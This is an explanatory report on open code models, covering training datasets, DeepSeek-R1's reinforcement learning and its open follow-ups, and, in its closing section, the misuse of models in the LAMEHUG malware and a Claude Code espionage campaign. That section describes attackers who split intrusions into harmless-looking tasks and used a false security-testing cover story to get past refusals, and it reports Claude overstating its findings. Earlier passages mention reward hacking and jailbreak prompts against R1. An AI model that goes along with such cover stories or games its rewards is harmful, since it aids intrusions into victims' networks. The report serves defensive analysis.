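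The Stack v2 grew partly because BigCode loosened its licence rule to include files with no detected licence as well as permissively licensed ones. It still excluded code under copyleft and commercial licences. Publishing code without a licence does not normally give others permission to reuse it, so BigCode could no longer treat the licence as a form of consent for those files. The author's main protection was to opt out.

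The 15-billion-parameter StarCoder2 matched or beat the 34-billion-parameter Code Llama. DeepSeek-Coder, a Chinese model with 33 billion parameters and undisclosed training data, was better at completing code in common languages, but StarCoder2 beat it on tests of mathematics and of reasoning about what a program does. The 7-billion-parameter StarCoder2 was oddly weak for its size, and Lozhkov and colleagues did not know why.

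Other developers have used the data heavily. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey of the field, calls The Stack family the most influential resource for the initial training of code models.

### OpenCoder's data pipeline

Models trained on The Stack v2 were not as good as the best models trained on private data. In *OpenCoder*, Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2024) blamed the quality of the data and built a new collection, RefineCode, with 960 billion tokens in 607 programming languages. Most of it came from GitHub, with additions from The Stack v2 and the web. They published the processing steps, reproducible training data, instruction examples and copies of the model saved during training.

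OpenCoder's developers first removed exact copies, which made up about 75% of the files, and then near-duplicates. From each group they kept the version with the most GitHub stars, which users give to projects they like, and the latest changes. They replaced personal data with placeholders and deleted the copyright notices at the top of more than 15% of files, which they considered repetitive and irrelevant to coding. Deleting the notices removed some of the authorship information that BigCode had built tools to help users find.

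More than 130 filtering rules then removed low-quality files. Some rules, such as limits on file size, apply to any text, while others apply to all code or to a single language. One Python rule checks how often a file uses "pass", a statement that does nothing. The team also cut Java from 449 gigabytes to 200 and HTML from 474 to 64 so that these languages would not take up too much of the training data.

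To find web pages about code, OpenCoder trained a simple classifier on 500,000 examples and ran it over Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. OpenCoder then looked for sites where the classifier had picked out many pages, marked the relevant sections by hand, and added the pages it had missed to the examples. Three rounds produced about 220 gigabytes of text.

The 8-billion-parameter OpenCoder was trained on 2.5 trillion tokens, with about three and a half passes over the data. In a final phase of 100 billion tokens, called annealing, the learning rate was lowered rapidly. The original mix supplied 84% of the data for this phase, and the rest was code for algorithm problems and synthetic examples generated by other models.

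### Changing one ingredient at a time

Huang and colleagues tested several of these choices on models with 1.5 billion parameters.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Remove duplicate repositories instead of duplicate files | Three times as many Python tokens left, but much lower scores |
| Keep only code with at least five GitHub stars | Lower scores |
| Leave the algorithm code and synthetic examples out of annealing | Much lower scores |
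| Mix the two sets of instruction data instead of using them in turn | HumanEval fell from 70.1% to 55.5% |
| Train on The Stack v2 instead of RefineCode | Less improvement for the same amount of training |

Removing duplicate repositories left 99 billion tokens of Python, but removing duplicates file by file would have eliminated files containing about 68 billion of them. Two projects can differ as a whole and still share most of their files, so the size of a dataset can overstate how much distinct code it contains.

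More surprisingly, the model trained on popular code, as measured by GitHub stars, predicted its own training data better but solved problems less well. Huang and colleagues think the popular code was cleaner but less varied, which made it easier to predict and left the model with less to learn. BigCode had seen the same effect with an earlier model, SantaCoder.

The team did instruction tuning first on a broad set of questions and answers, then on a smaller, better set of coding tasks. The order may matter because millions of weaker examples would outweigh the better ones if the two sets were mixed.

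The annealing result is harder to interpret because some of the gain may come from training on problems in the same format as the benchmarks, and might not carry over to work on large projects. The team found its algorithm code by searching for phrases such as "leetcode" and "def solution", and much of the synthetic data consisted of short functions with tests. HumanEval and MBPP, the two benchmarks used for this comparison, also consist of short, self-contained Python problems.

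OpenCoder's final scores fit that suspicion. The instruction-trained 8-billion-parameter model solved 83.5% of HumanEval, against 72.6% for the much larger StarCoder2 and 88.4% for Alibaba's 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder. On LiveCodeBench, which has newer contest problems, OpenCoder scored 23.2%, close to StarCoder2's 20.4% and far below Qwen's 37.6%. OpenCoder was the best fully open code model of its size (one released with its weights, data, training code and method), but it still scored below the best model with private training data. Qwen had also trained on about nine times as many tokens.

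OpenCoder's openness is also limited. Some of its synthetic data came from a Qwen model that rewrote examples produced with OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. Others can inspect those examples, but not the data used to train the models that wrote them.

### Do models repeat the bugs they have seen?

Public training data lets researchers study how particular examples affect a model's behaviour. *Model See, Model Do?* (Al-Kaswan, Spiess and colleagues, 2026) examined whether a code model's preference for a bug or its fix depends on which of the two was in its training data. The study used 16,899 single-statement bugs, such as a wrong number, operator or variable name, each paired with its fix, from open-source Java projects.

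The researchers checked the buggy and fixed versions of each pair against a Bloom filter of The Stack v2. The filter holds 50-character pieces taken at regular intervals, so a short line could fall between two of them. They therefore added surrounding code on both sides until each query had at least 99 characters, not counting spaces and line breaks. A query of that length is guaranteed to contain a complete piece if the passage is in the data. For 67% of the pairs, neither version was in the data. Only the fixed version appeared for 14%, only the buggy version for 7%, and both for 13%.

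The main tests used StarCoder2 and two other models whose code data came largely from The Stack v2: SmolLM3 from Hugging Face and Mellum from the software company JetBrains. Each model received the code before the faulty line and wrote five continuations. The researchers counted only continuations that exactly matched the bug or the fix.

The models wrote the bug more often than the fix in every group, even when the training data contained only the fix. They repeated bugs most often when the data contained only the bug. Having only the fix in the data helped StarCoder2 slightly and SmolLM3 hardly at all.

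Al-Kaswan and colleagues also compared the probabilities that the models gave to the tokens in each version, and the result depended on the measure. By average token probability, the 7-billion-parameter StarCoder2 scored the fix higher in 60% of pairs when its training data contained only the fix, but in 38% when the data contained only the bug. By the probability of the least likely token, it scored the fix higher in 68% of pairs when the data contained only the fix and 78% when the data contained only the bug. The researchers take the second measure as a sign that models have learned something about correct code beyond memorisation. That may be right, but fixes did better on this measure when the model had been trained on only the bug, so it does not simply reflect the training data.

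The type of bug also mattered. Models reliably preferred the fix when the bug was a wrong operator, but when it was a wrong number, they often preferred whichever version they had seen.

The study shows a link between the bugs in a model's training data and the bugs it repeats, but it cannot establish how much of the link is causal. The bugs that appeared in the data without their fixes had survived an average of 14,152 changes to their projects, more than twice the average for all pairs. Such bugs may look especially natural, which would make both programmers and models more likely to miss them. A stronger test would train two identical models, one with the buggy files and one without. Because the data is public, anyone who can pay for the training could run this test.

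Researchers can also check the data without running a model. An earlier study cited by Al-Kaswan and colleagues found that 17% of the files in The Stack v2 were outdated copies, and that about 17% of the newer versions fixed bugs. A developer could replace the outdated files before training.

### Few developers publish their data

Al-Kaswan and colleagues had few models to choose from. In October 2025, only two of the top 50 models on EvalPlus, a leaderboard that uses extended versions of HumanEval and MBPP, had open training data, and both were versions of StarCoder2. The count is rough, because OpenCoder had reported better scores than StarCoder2 on the same tests. Either the leaderboard did not list OpenCoder or the researchers did not count its data as open.

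Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases in August 2026 and found that none included the data recipe required by the Open Source Initiative's definition. Some developers still release fully open models. Mozilla cites a Swiss public consortium that released a national model with its weights, data and training code. SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model from 2025, used only public datasets. The Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, released its OLMo model with the training data, training software and tests. These general language models can also write code, but specialised code models with public data remain scarce.

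Huang and colleagues attribute the scarcity to limited resources, ethical concerns and the competitive advantage of secrecy. Their own experiments help explain the competitive motive, because careful data selection improved their models a great deal. A developer that publishes its data as well as its weights lets rivals easily copy that selection when they build new models.

Copyright gives developers another reason to withhold training data. Some lawyers and programmers argue that a model is a derivative work of its training code and must follow that code's licences, while others think US law allows the training as fair use. By 2023, programmers had sued over GitHub Copilot. A list of training files would help authors show that a developer had used their work. Publishing the files themselves could also infringe copyright, even if training on them does not.

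Li and colleagues note that European rules may require developers to tell people how their personal information is used and to let them correct or delete it, which is difficult if the data is secret. But releasing the dataset also spreads any personal details that the filters missed.

Users put little pressure on model developers to change this. In Mozilla's 2026 survey, 79% of developers used open models, and their main complaints were about computing costs, security and maintenance.

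## DeepSeek-R1 and the open reproduction of code reasoning

In September 2024, while open projects were working on their training data, OpenAI released an early version of o1, a new kind of model that works through a problem in text, often at length, before it answers. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the company trained o1 with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task, receives a score and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. The model improved with more of this training and with more time to reason about each problem. In simulated Codeforces contests, it earned a rating of 1,673, better than 89% of human competitors. GPT-4o, which answers without long reasoning, earned 808, better than 11%.

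OpenAI kept the weights private, said little about the method and hid the reasoning, so users saw only a summary that the model wrote. It cited user experience and competitive advantage as reasons for hiding the reasoning. It also wanted to monitor the reasoning for signs of problems such as manipulation, and thought this would work only if it did not train the model to make its reasoning presentable.

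In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model with similar scores. Anyone could download the weights under the MIT licence and read the model's reasoning in full, and DeepSeek published a paper on how it trained R1.

### Rewarding programs that pass their tests

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes two models. The team built the first, R1-Zero, from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a mixture-of-experts model that has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token. V3-Base could continue text but had not been trained to follow instructions. The team applied reinforcement learning without first training it on worked examples, because they suspected that human examples would limit the methods it could find.

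For a contest problem, the model wrote out its reasoning and then a program, and DeepSeek's software ran the program against tests. The main reward depended only on the test results. A second reward encouraged the model to mark where its reasoning ended and its answer began, but neither reward depended on the content of the reasoning.

DeepSeek-R1's code training data consisted of 17,000 contest problems and 8,000 bug-fixing tasks from GitHub. The model also trained on mathematics, science and logic. With weak tests, the training would have rewarded wrong programs. Codeforces and AtCoder do not publish their full tests, so DeepSeek had one of its earlier models write programs that generate test inputs. The team discarded tests that known correct solutions failed, then chose from the rest those that known wrong solutions failed.

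The training method is called Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. R1-Zero made 16 attempts at each problem, and the training program compared each attempt's reward with those of the rest of the group. The result is the attempt's advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose the model makes four attempts and one passes. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. The passing attempt has an advantage of 0.75/0.433, or about +1.73, and each failure has −0.25/0.433, or about −0.58. The training program makes the tokens of the passing attempt more probable and those of the failures less probable, in proportion to their advantages. It limits how much the model can change in one step and penalises it for differing too much from a recent copy of itself.

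If all four attempts pass, or all four fail, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. Leaving aside the reward for format, the model then learns nothing from the problem, because no attempt is better or worse than the others. The useful problems are those the model solves some of the time. Rare successes also get more weight. If one attempt in 16 passes, its advantage is +3.87, while that of each failure is −0.26.

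An older method, PPO, trains a second model, usually about as large as the one being trained, to predict the final reward from a partial answer. This takes a lot of memory, and the prediction is hard when the rest of the answer may abandon the initial approach. GRPO needs no second model, but it gives every token in an attempt the same advantage. Training on a passing attempt that contains a wrong step therefore makes that step more probable too, and only comparison over many attempts can correct this.

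Guo and colleagues chose not to use a neural network to score the reasoning tasks, because a model can learn to raise its score without getting better. They saw this with a network that scored helpfulness, where the reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces problems fell. Tests are harder to exploit, but it is still possible if they are badly built, as the "PASSED" script showed on SWE-bench Pro.

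During training, R1-Zero's answers grew much longer, and words such as "mistake", "check" and "wait" became five to seven times as frequent. "Wait" hardly appeared at first and became common only after step 8,000 of 10,400. On LiveCodeBench, R1-Zero solved 50.0% of problems, while DeepSeek-V3, the company's ordinary chat model built on the same base, solved 36.2%.

The model may have learned these habits from examples, since V3-Base was trained on web pages that included many answers by OpenAI's models. To check, Guo and colleagues applied the same training to Qwen2-Math-7B, which came out a month before o1. The trained version solved 22.3% of problems from AIME 2024, an American mathematics contest for school students, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's instruction-trained version. So a model does not need to have seen o1's style of reasoning, though it will certainly have seen people work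 through problems and correct themselves.

### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. To make R1, DeepSeek went back to V3-Base and fine-tuned it on a few thousand readable examples, which people and DeepSeek-V3 had produced by rewriting R1-Zero's output, then trained it with reinforcement learning. DeepSeek used the resulting model to write several solutions per problem for many problems and kept the correct ones, about 600,000 in total. It added about 200,000 examples of other work, including writing and program repair, and fine-tuned on the combined data.

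A last round of reinforcement learning added rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness. Neural networks produced these rewards, so DeepSeek used them only in the final 400 steps. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains this order by saying that new reasoning skills are fragile, so the model needs to consolidate them under strict rewards before training on looser ones.

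Reinforcement learning and fine-tuning helped with different tasks. After the first round of reinforcement learning, the model solved 63.5% of LiveCodeBench, and the finished R1 solved only slightly more, 65.9%. On Aider, which tests editing existing code in several languages, the score rose most, from 25.6% to 44.8%, with the fine-tuning that included software engineering examples.

Training R1-Zero and R1 and creating the fine-tuning data took 147,000 GPU-hours, or $294,000 at an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. This does not include training V3-Base or the trial runs on smaller models.

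### R1's scores beside o1's

Guo and colleagues compared R1 with the December 2024 version of o1 and with two models that do not reason at length.

| Test | DeepSeek-V3 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | 36.2% | 38.9% | 63.4% | 65.9% |
| Codeforces rating | 1,134 | 717 | 2,061 | 2,029 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 42.0% | 50.8% | 48.9% | 49.2% |
| Aider | 49.6% | 45.3% | 61.7% | 53.3% |

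DeepSeek took o1's scores from published reports because o1 was hard to access from mainland China, so the test conditions may have differed. The gaps on the first three tests are too small to rank R1 and o1. On contest problems, the open-weight R1 had caught up with o1, then the best closed reasoning model, about four months after OpenAI first showed o1. Newer open and closed models have since passed both.

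R1 solved far more contest problems than V3, but it improved less at repairing code in real repositories. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests such repairs, it solved only seven percentage points more than V3, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did slightly better than either reasoning model. Guo and colleagues explain that they had done little reinforcement learning on such tasks because testing a repair takes so long.

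The download also lacked the separate filter that DeepSeek used in its own service to check conversations for harmful content. When the team combined dangerous questions with prompts designed to defeat refusals, R1 gave an unsafe answer 85.9% of the time without the filter and 4.3% with it. DeepSeek advised companies that build on the weights to add their own filter.

### Teaching smaller models with R1's answers

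DeepSeek also used the 800,000 examples, about 211,000 of them on code, to fine-tune six smaller models from the Qwen and Llama families. This method, called distillation, trains a smaller student model to predict the text of a larger teacher model. It requires the teacher's text but not its weights. By hiding o1's reasoning, OpenAI withheld the text most useful for distillation. US companies have since accused Chinese developers of distilling their models without permission.

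The student models did well on LiveCodeBench for their size. The 7-billion-parameter model solved 37.6% of problems and the 32-billion-parameter model solved 57.2%, compared with 32.9% for GPT-4o.

Guo and colleagues then tested whether a small model could match distillation through reinforcement learning alone. They trained Qwen2.5-32B for more than 10,000 steps on mathematics, code and science. It reached 40.2% on LiveCodeBench, 17 points below the distilled model built on the same base. One possible reason, based on the advantage formula, is that a weak model fails every attempt at a hard problem and so learns nothing from it, whereas a teacher's solution provides a training signal at every token. Distillation still requires a trained teacher, however, and Guo and colleagues expect further progress to need stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

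### Three open follow-ups

Because R1's reasoning was visible, outsiders could distil the model too. In March 2025 Hugging Face's *Open R1* (2025), part of a project to rebuild R1 in the open, presented two models called OlympicCoder. The team collected more than 10,000 Codeforces problems, used R1 to generate nearly 100,000 solutions with reasoning, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on the C++ solutions. The larger model scored higher than R1 on problems from the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for school students, which shows that a distilled model can outperform the original on the narrow kind of task it was trained for.

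Hugging Face also found that public tests can be weak. Codeforces cuts off any test longer than about 500 characters when it displays it, so public datasets contain only the short, easy ones. R1's solutions to seven problems had passed all the public tests, but all seven failed when the team submitted them to Codeforces. The sample is small, but the problem affects anyone who uses such tests as a reward.

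A month later Nvidia researchers released a much larger dataset. *OpenCodeReasoning* (Ahmad, Narenthiran et al., 2025) reports that R1 wrote its 736,712 Python solutions to 28,904 contest problems. The researchers trained models on these solutions using only fine-tuning, and their models did better than those DeepSeek had distilled from R1. At 7 billion parameters, their best model solved 51.3% of LiveCodeBench, against 38.0% for DeepSeek's. At 32 billion the scores were 61.8% and 58.1%, and R1 itself scored 65.6%. Accuracy was still rising at the full size of the dataset, and adding new and harder problems produced the biggest gains.

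Ahmad and colleagues started with 445,618 solutions to problems with tests, and picked out the 151,251 that passed and an equal number that failed every test. A model trained on the correct solutions scored 47.0%, one trained on the wrong solutions scored 52.3%, and one trained on all the solutions scored 54.1%. They found that the wrong solutions belonged to harder problems. The experiment therefore shows that filtering for correctness can do harm by removing hard problems, and that a failed attempt at a hard problem can still contain useful reasoning. It does not show that the mistakes themselves help a model learn.

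DeepCoder, from April 2025, added reinforcement learning to DeepSeek's distilled model with 14 billion parameters. According to Agentica's *DeepCoder 14B Preview* (2025), the developers trained it on about 24,000 problems with tests, using a version of GRPO. Its Codeforces rating rose from 1,791 to 1,936, close to R1's 1,948, according to *Open, Compact Code Generator*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The article puts o3-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model, at 1,918 and o1 at 1,991, but both were set to low effort, so DeepCoder had not caught up with them at their best. On LiveCodeBench, DeepCoder solved 60.6% of problems, according to Briefly's *Agentica Project's Open Source DeepCoder Model Outperforms OpenAI's O1 on Coding Benchmarks*. DeepSeek had measured 53.1% for the starting model on a slightly different set of problems.

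The tests cause most of the difficulty with this training. Each reward requires running a program on many inputs, and the chips that train the model can sit idle during the tests. DeepCoder's developers rearranged the work so that it took weeks instead of months, and published the changes.

### From contest problems to coding agents

The same method can train a coding agent, but each attempt then takes dozens of commands and edits and needs its own working copy of a software project. R1's developers had avoided this extra work. SWE-Gym, released in December 2024, gave others 2,438 repair tasks from real Python projects for such training. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on 491 successful runs by GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on these tasks raised its score on SWE-bench Verified from 7.0% to 20.6%. The score reached 32.0% when a second model chose among several attempts.

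SWE-Gym's agent thus learned from closed models. In July 2025 DeepCoder's developers, Agentica and Together AI, released DeepSWE, trained by reinforcement learning alone. They started from Alibaba's Qwen3-32B and used about 4,500 repair tasks, with a reward of 1 if the final code passed the tests and 0 otherwise. DeepSWE solved 42.2% of SWE-bench Verified on the first try and 59% when it could choose among 16 attempts. The developers published the data, code and training logs. OpenAI later found faults in SWE-bench Verified that make the exact scores doubtful, but these faults probably matter less for measuring the gain between two versions of one model.

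### Open-weight models at the Informatics Olympiad

The IOI has been a popular test of code reasoning because its problems are new each year and the organisers publish the full test cases afterwards. It has six problems worth 100 points each, with partial credit for subtasks, and contestants may submit up to 50 programs per problem.

OpenAI trained a special version of o1 for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, where it scored 213 points and placed in the 49th percentile. With 10,000 submissions per problem instead of the permitted 50, it would have scored 362, enough for a gold medal. The model could write winning programs but could not reliably pick them out from its other attempts. In March 2025, Hugging Face tested more than 40 models on the same problems with the 50-submission limit, and none scored high enough for a bronze medal.

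*Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (Samadi, Ficek and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for choosing which generated programs to submit. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b wrote 5,000 candidate programs for each subtask of the 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI). It also wrote programs to generate test inputs and others to check that the inputs obeyed the rules. The researchers ran every candidate on 100 of these inputs and grouped candidates that produced identical outputs. The model then judged a tournament between the groups, comparing programs from two groups at a time and choosing the better one. The researchers submitted programs from the groups with the most wins.

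This scored 446.75 points, just above the gold threshold of 438.3, and was the first gold-level score by an open-weight model. Random picks from the same pool scored 300. Generating only 50 programs per subtask and choosing among them the same way scored 332, so the result depended on both the large pool and the selection.

By September 2026 much smaller models could do it. Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, trained an Nvidia model that uses 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters at a time. With one attempt per problem, it scored 130 points on the 2025 contest. Fine-tuning on 1.2 million solutions by DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a later open-weight model, raised this to 280, and reinforcement learning raised it to 291. The score reached 468 when the team let the model submit ten programs, receive its scores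 and try again, for five rounds.

For the 2026 contest the team used a model with 550 billion parameters, fine-tuned on solutions by GLM-5.2, another Chinese open-weight model. They ran it during the contest but outside the official ranking, without internet access. It scored 535.4 points, compared with 498.27 for the best human contestant, making it the first AI system to outscore the top contestant on an IOI problem set. The model had the same time and submission limits as the contestants, but it ran on up to 760 of Nvidia's newest chips.

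Ficek and colleagues accepted a weaker model to get more attempts. Quantizing its weights to 4 bits and predicting several tokens at a time together cut its single-attempt score on the 2025 problems from 59.4% to 52.8%, but made it generate text 3.7 times as fast. In later runs on the 2026 problems, their simpler general method averaged 522 points, so the special preparations for the contest may have added little.

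### What outsiders could and could not repeat

Researchers outside DeepSeek reproduced its distillation and improved on it. They also showed, with DeepCoder and DeepSWE, that rewarding models for passing tests works at moderate sizes. According to VentureBeat's *DeepCoder delivers top coding performance in efficient 14B open model*, DeepCoder's developers released its training data, code and logs, so others can repeat all of that training.

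None of these projects rebuilt R1 from scratch. DeepSeek published the model's weights and the code for running it, but not its training data. The R1 paper announces a public release of the data but gives only the placeholder "xxx" for the address. In March 2025, Hugging Face still listed its own 32-billion-parameter version of R1-Zero as future work. The closest substitute for an independent test at that size is DeepSeek's own experiment with Qwen2.5-32B.

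OlympicCoder and OpenCodeReasoning were trained on R1's answers, and DeepCoder started from a model that had also been trained on them. As with OpenCoder's synthetic data, others can inspect these answers but not the training data of the model that wrote them. DeepSWE did not use R1, but it started from Qwen3-32B, which Alibaba had already trained to reason using unpublished data. Even the 2026 Olympiad team, which described its method in detail, could not publish all its training data because it did not have the right to share some of it.

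### New ability or better odds

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or makes it use existing ones more reliably. They usually test this with pass@k, the chance that a model solves a problem at least once in k tries. A base model that solves a problem on 1% of tries has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 tries. Training that raises the rate to 50% helps a lot if someone wants one answer, but it barely changes pass@256. If the trained model leads at one try but the base model catches up at hundreds, the training has mostly made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve.

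Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) recount in *What RL Brings to Reasoning* that a 2025 study by Yue and colleagues found this pattern. They also ran their own experiments to find where the improvement lies. They trained a copy of a small Qwen model (4 billion parameters) by reinforcement learning, which raised its score on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. Then they had the untrained model write the answers, but used the trained model's choice wherever the two disagreed about the most likely next token. This changed only about 4% of tokens but recovered 90.5% of the gain. Making the untrained model begin with "Alright", as the trained one always did, recovered 35%.

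This fits the view that the base model could already do most of the reasoning and needed steering at a few points. The 4% figure understates how much the borrowed tokens helped, though, because each one changes what comes after it, and the answers became nearly twice as long. The base model also could not have found the right 4% by itself. The mixture kept more variety than the trained model. Given 256 tries, it solved 67.5% of the problems, while the trained model solved 61.4%. After training, the model could apparently no longer find some solutions it would otherwise have found.

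*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) takes the other side, arguing that training improves the small steps a model can already sometimes manage, which lets it complete long chains of steps that were out of its reach. If a model gets each step of a 20-step solution right 60% of the time, it will complete the whole solution about once in 27,000 tries. If training raises each step to 95%, it will succeed 36% of the time. Part of the disagreement is therefore about whether solving a new problem through more reliable steps counts as a new ability. The answer a study gets will also depend on how long its problems are and how many tries it allows.

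Much of this evidence comes from mathematics. For code, Ficek and colleagues report that the whole course of training raised their small model's score on the 2025 Olympiad from 272 to 461 points when it could make 200 attempts and keep the best result for each subtask. Training therefore did more than make a single attempt more likely to succeed. However, most of the gain on single attempts came from a stronger teacher's solutions, which can contain methods the student would never have found itself. Reinforcement learning added little, but the version they kept had only 39 steps of it, compared with more than 10,000 for R1-Zero.

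A base model's scores before further training are a poor guide to what others can build from it once its weights are public. DeepSeek trained V3-Base into R1-Zero for about $202,000 in computing, without any worked examples of reasoning.

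## Qwen2.5-Coder in malware and in safety research

OlympicCoder and SWE-Gym's agent both started from Qwen2.5-Coder, a family of code models that Alibaba released in 2024. The models come in six sizes, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, so people with very different hardware could use them. In *Qwen2.5-Coder Technical Report*, Hui, Yang and colleagues (2024) describe the licensing as permissive and say the largest model matched GPT-4o at coding. The range of sizes, the licence and the models' coding ability made the family an obvious base for other people's work.

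Alibaba built Qwen2.5-Coder by training its general Qwen2.5 models on about 5.5 trillion more tokens. The code came from public GitHub repositories in 92 programming languages. The team also took tutorials, documentation and blog posts from Common Crawl and filtered them in four stages with small classifiers. The filtering raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's average on HumanEval and MBPP from 41.6% to 46.8%. An earlier Alibaba code model generated synthetic examples, and the team kept only code that ran.

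Most of the training used single files. A later phase of about 300 billion tokens used longer passages from whole repositories, and instruction tuning came last.

The final training mix was 70% code, 20% ordinary text and 10% mathematics. Hui and colleagues write that it outperformed training on code alone, but in their figures for the 7-billion-parameter model, the code-only version scored slightly higher on common coding tests (49.8% against 48.3%) and much lower on school mathematics problems (23.8% against 64.5%). So the mix gave up a little coding skill to produce a model that could also handle ordinary language. Such a model can turn a plain description of a task into working commands, and in 2025 a group of hackers used Qwen2.5-Coder to do this.

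### LAMEHUG

In July 2025 Ukraine's national computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, reported a malicious program it named LAMEHUG. According to CERT-UA's *APT28 Targets Security and Defence Sector with AI-Powered Software* (2025), the attackers posed as a ministry official and emailed government bodies from a hijacked account. The program in the attachment gathered basic information about the victim's computer, searched for documents and sent them out.

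CERT-UA linked the attack "with moderate confidence" to APT28, a hacking group that it says Russian special services control. Mishcon de Reya's *Russian "LameHug" malware uses GenAI to automate attacks* (2025) points out that CERT-UA gave no reasons for the attribution. Google later blamed the same group without hedging. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) calls the program PROMPTSTEAL and describes it as the first malware Google had seen querying a language model in a live operation.

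The LAMEHUG malware contained written descriptions of what to collect, but not the commands for collecting it. It sent the descriptions to Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct through Hugging Face's API, probably with stolen access tokens, and ran whatever commands the model returned. People had already chosen the victims, written the email and decided what to steal.

Because the descriptions were fixed, a short script written in advance could have done the same job. In *The emerging use of malware invoking AI*, the security company Wiz makes this argument about several incidents. The attackers could have generated the code on their own machines, tested it and packed it into the malware. Code generated during an attack varied from one run to the next and seems to have failed in a number of cases, sometimes because the model refused.

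The attackers may have hoped to avoid detection. Security software often recognises malware by known pieces of code, and commands that do not exist until the program runs are harder to spot. But *Researchers expose MalTerminal, an LLM-enabled malware pioneer*, a Security Affairs article on research by the security company SentinelLabs, notes that such programs carry prompts and access keys. Defenders can search for both, and the malware stops working properly if someone revokes the keys.

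LAMEHUG shared this weakness because its attackers used Qwen2.5-Coder through Hugging Face, much as they would have used a closed model. Hugging Face could have revoked the access tokens, and its logs could have helped investigators. If the attackers had run their own copy of the model on a server they controlled, no host could have done either.

Google found another program, PROMPTFLUX, that used Google's closed Gemini model to rewrite its own code. The program was still experimental and could not yet break into a computer or network. Google disabled the accounts and other resources behind it and used what it had learned to strengthen Gemini's safeguards.

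In Axios' *AI-powered malware is here* (2025), Billy Leonard of Google's threat intelligence team contrasted this with open models, asking whether hackers who download them can "turn down the guardrails". They can, since fine-tuning removes trained refusals. But LAMEHUG's developers may not have needed to, because requests to list a computer's hardware or copy documents look like routine administration when taken one at a time, and refusing them all would annoy many honest users.

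### Espionage with Claude Code

Two months later Anthropic detected a much more ambitious operation that used Anthropic's own closed model through Claude Code, the company's coding agent. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group and reports that the group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins.

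The attackers built a system that split each intrusion into small technical tasks, each of which looked legitimate by itself, and passed them to several copies of Claude. They told Claude that they worked for real security firms and were testing defences. Claude then searched networks for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tried stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data by its value to intelligence services. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from searching to breaking in. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work.

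That estimate measures a share of the work, which is weak evidence of how well the work went. Claude often overstated its findings. It reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the attackers had to check its claims. Most of the software was ordinary open-source security tools, but having an agent run them and decide what to do next was new.

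Claude contributed far more to this campaign than Qwen2.5-Coder did to LAMEHUG. The safeguards of a closed service did not prevent the attack, because the group used a cover story to get past Claude's training to refuse harmful requests. Anthropic eventually detected the sustained activity through its monitoring. Over ten days, the company banned accounts as it identified them, notified victims and worked with the authorities. If the group had run an open-weight model privately, the victims might still have noticed the break-ins, but no model provider would have been able to warn them.

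In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, published by Anthropic, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About 80% had misused Claude Code. About 69% had sought help developing tools, mostly malware, while only 6.5% had used Claude to move from one computer to another inside a victim's network. The share of accounts that Anthropic scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues think attackers are using AI for more dangerous work, though they say better detection may explain part of the rise.

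Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes more serious cases from December 2025 to August 2026. One Russian-speaking espionage group targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. It used AI agents to test whether security products detected its malware and to rebuild any that was detected. Criminals whom Anthropic links to the ShinyHunters extortion group stole an AI access key from one victim and used it for about three weeks to attack others. Stolen keys are a problem for any hosted model, open or closed, because the activity first appears under an innocent customer's name.

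### Why the counts do not settle the question

These reports contain far more attacks with Claude than CERT-UA and Google describe with Qwen2.5-Coder. The difference does not show that closed models are more dangerous, because Anthropic can examine activity on its own service, while nobody can do the same for a model running on a criminal's own computer. Anthropic acknowledges that it sees only the use of Claude.

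The number of known misuse cases is the number of actual cases multiplied by the share that someone detects and publishes. Suppose attackers misuse a closed model 1,000 times and its developer reports 20% of the cases, while they misuse private copies of open models 5,000 times and investigators trace and publish 1%. The public record then contains 200 cases involving the closed model and 50 involving open models, although attackers misused the open models five times as often. The record would contain the same 50 cases if attackers had misused the open models only 500 times and investigators had traced 10%. Nobody knows the detection rate for private use, so the number of known cases is not enough to determine whether attackers misuse open models more than closed ones.

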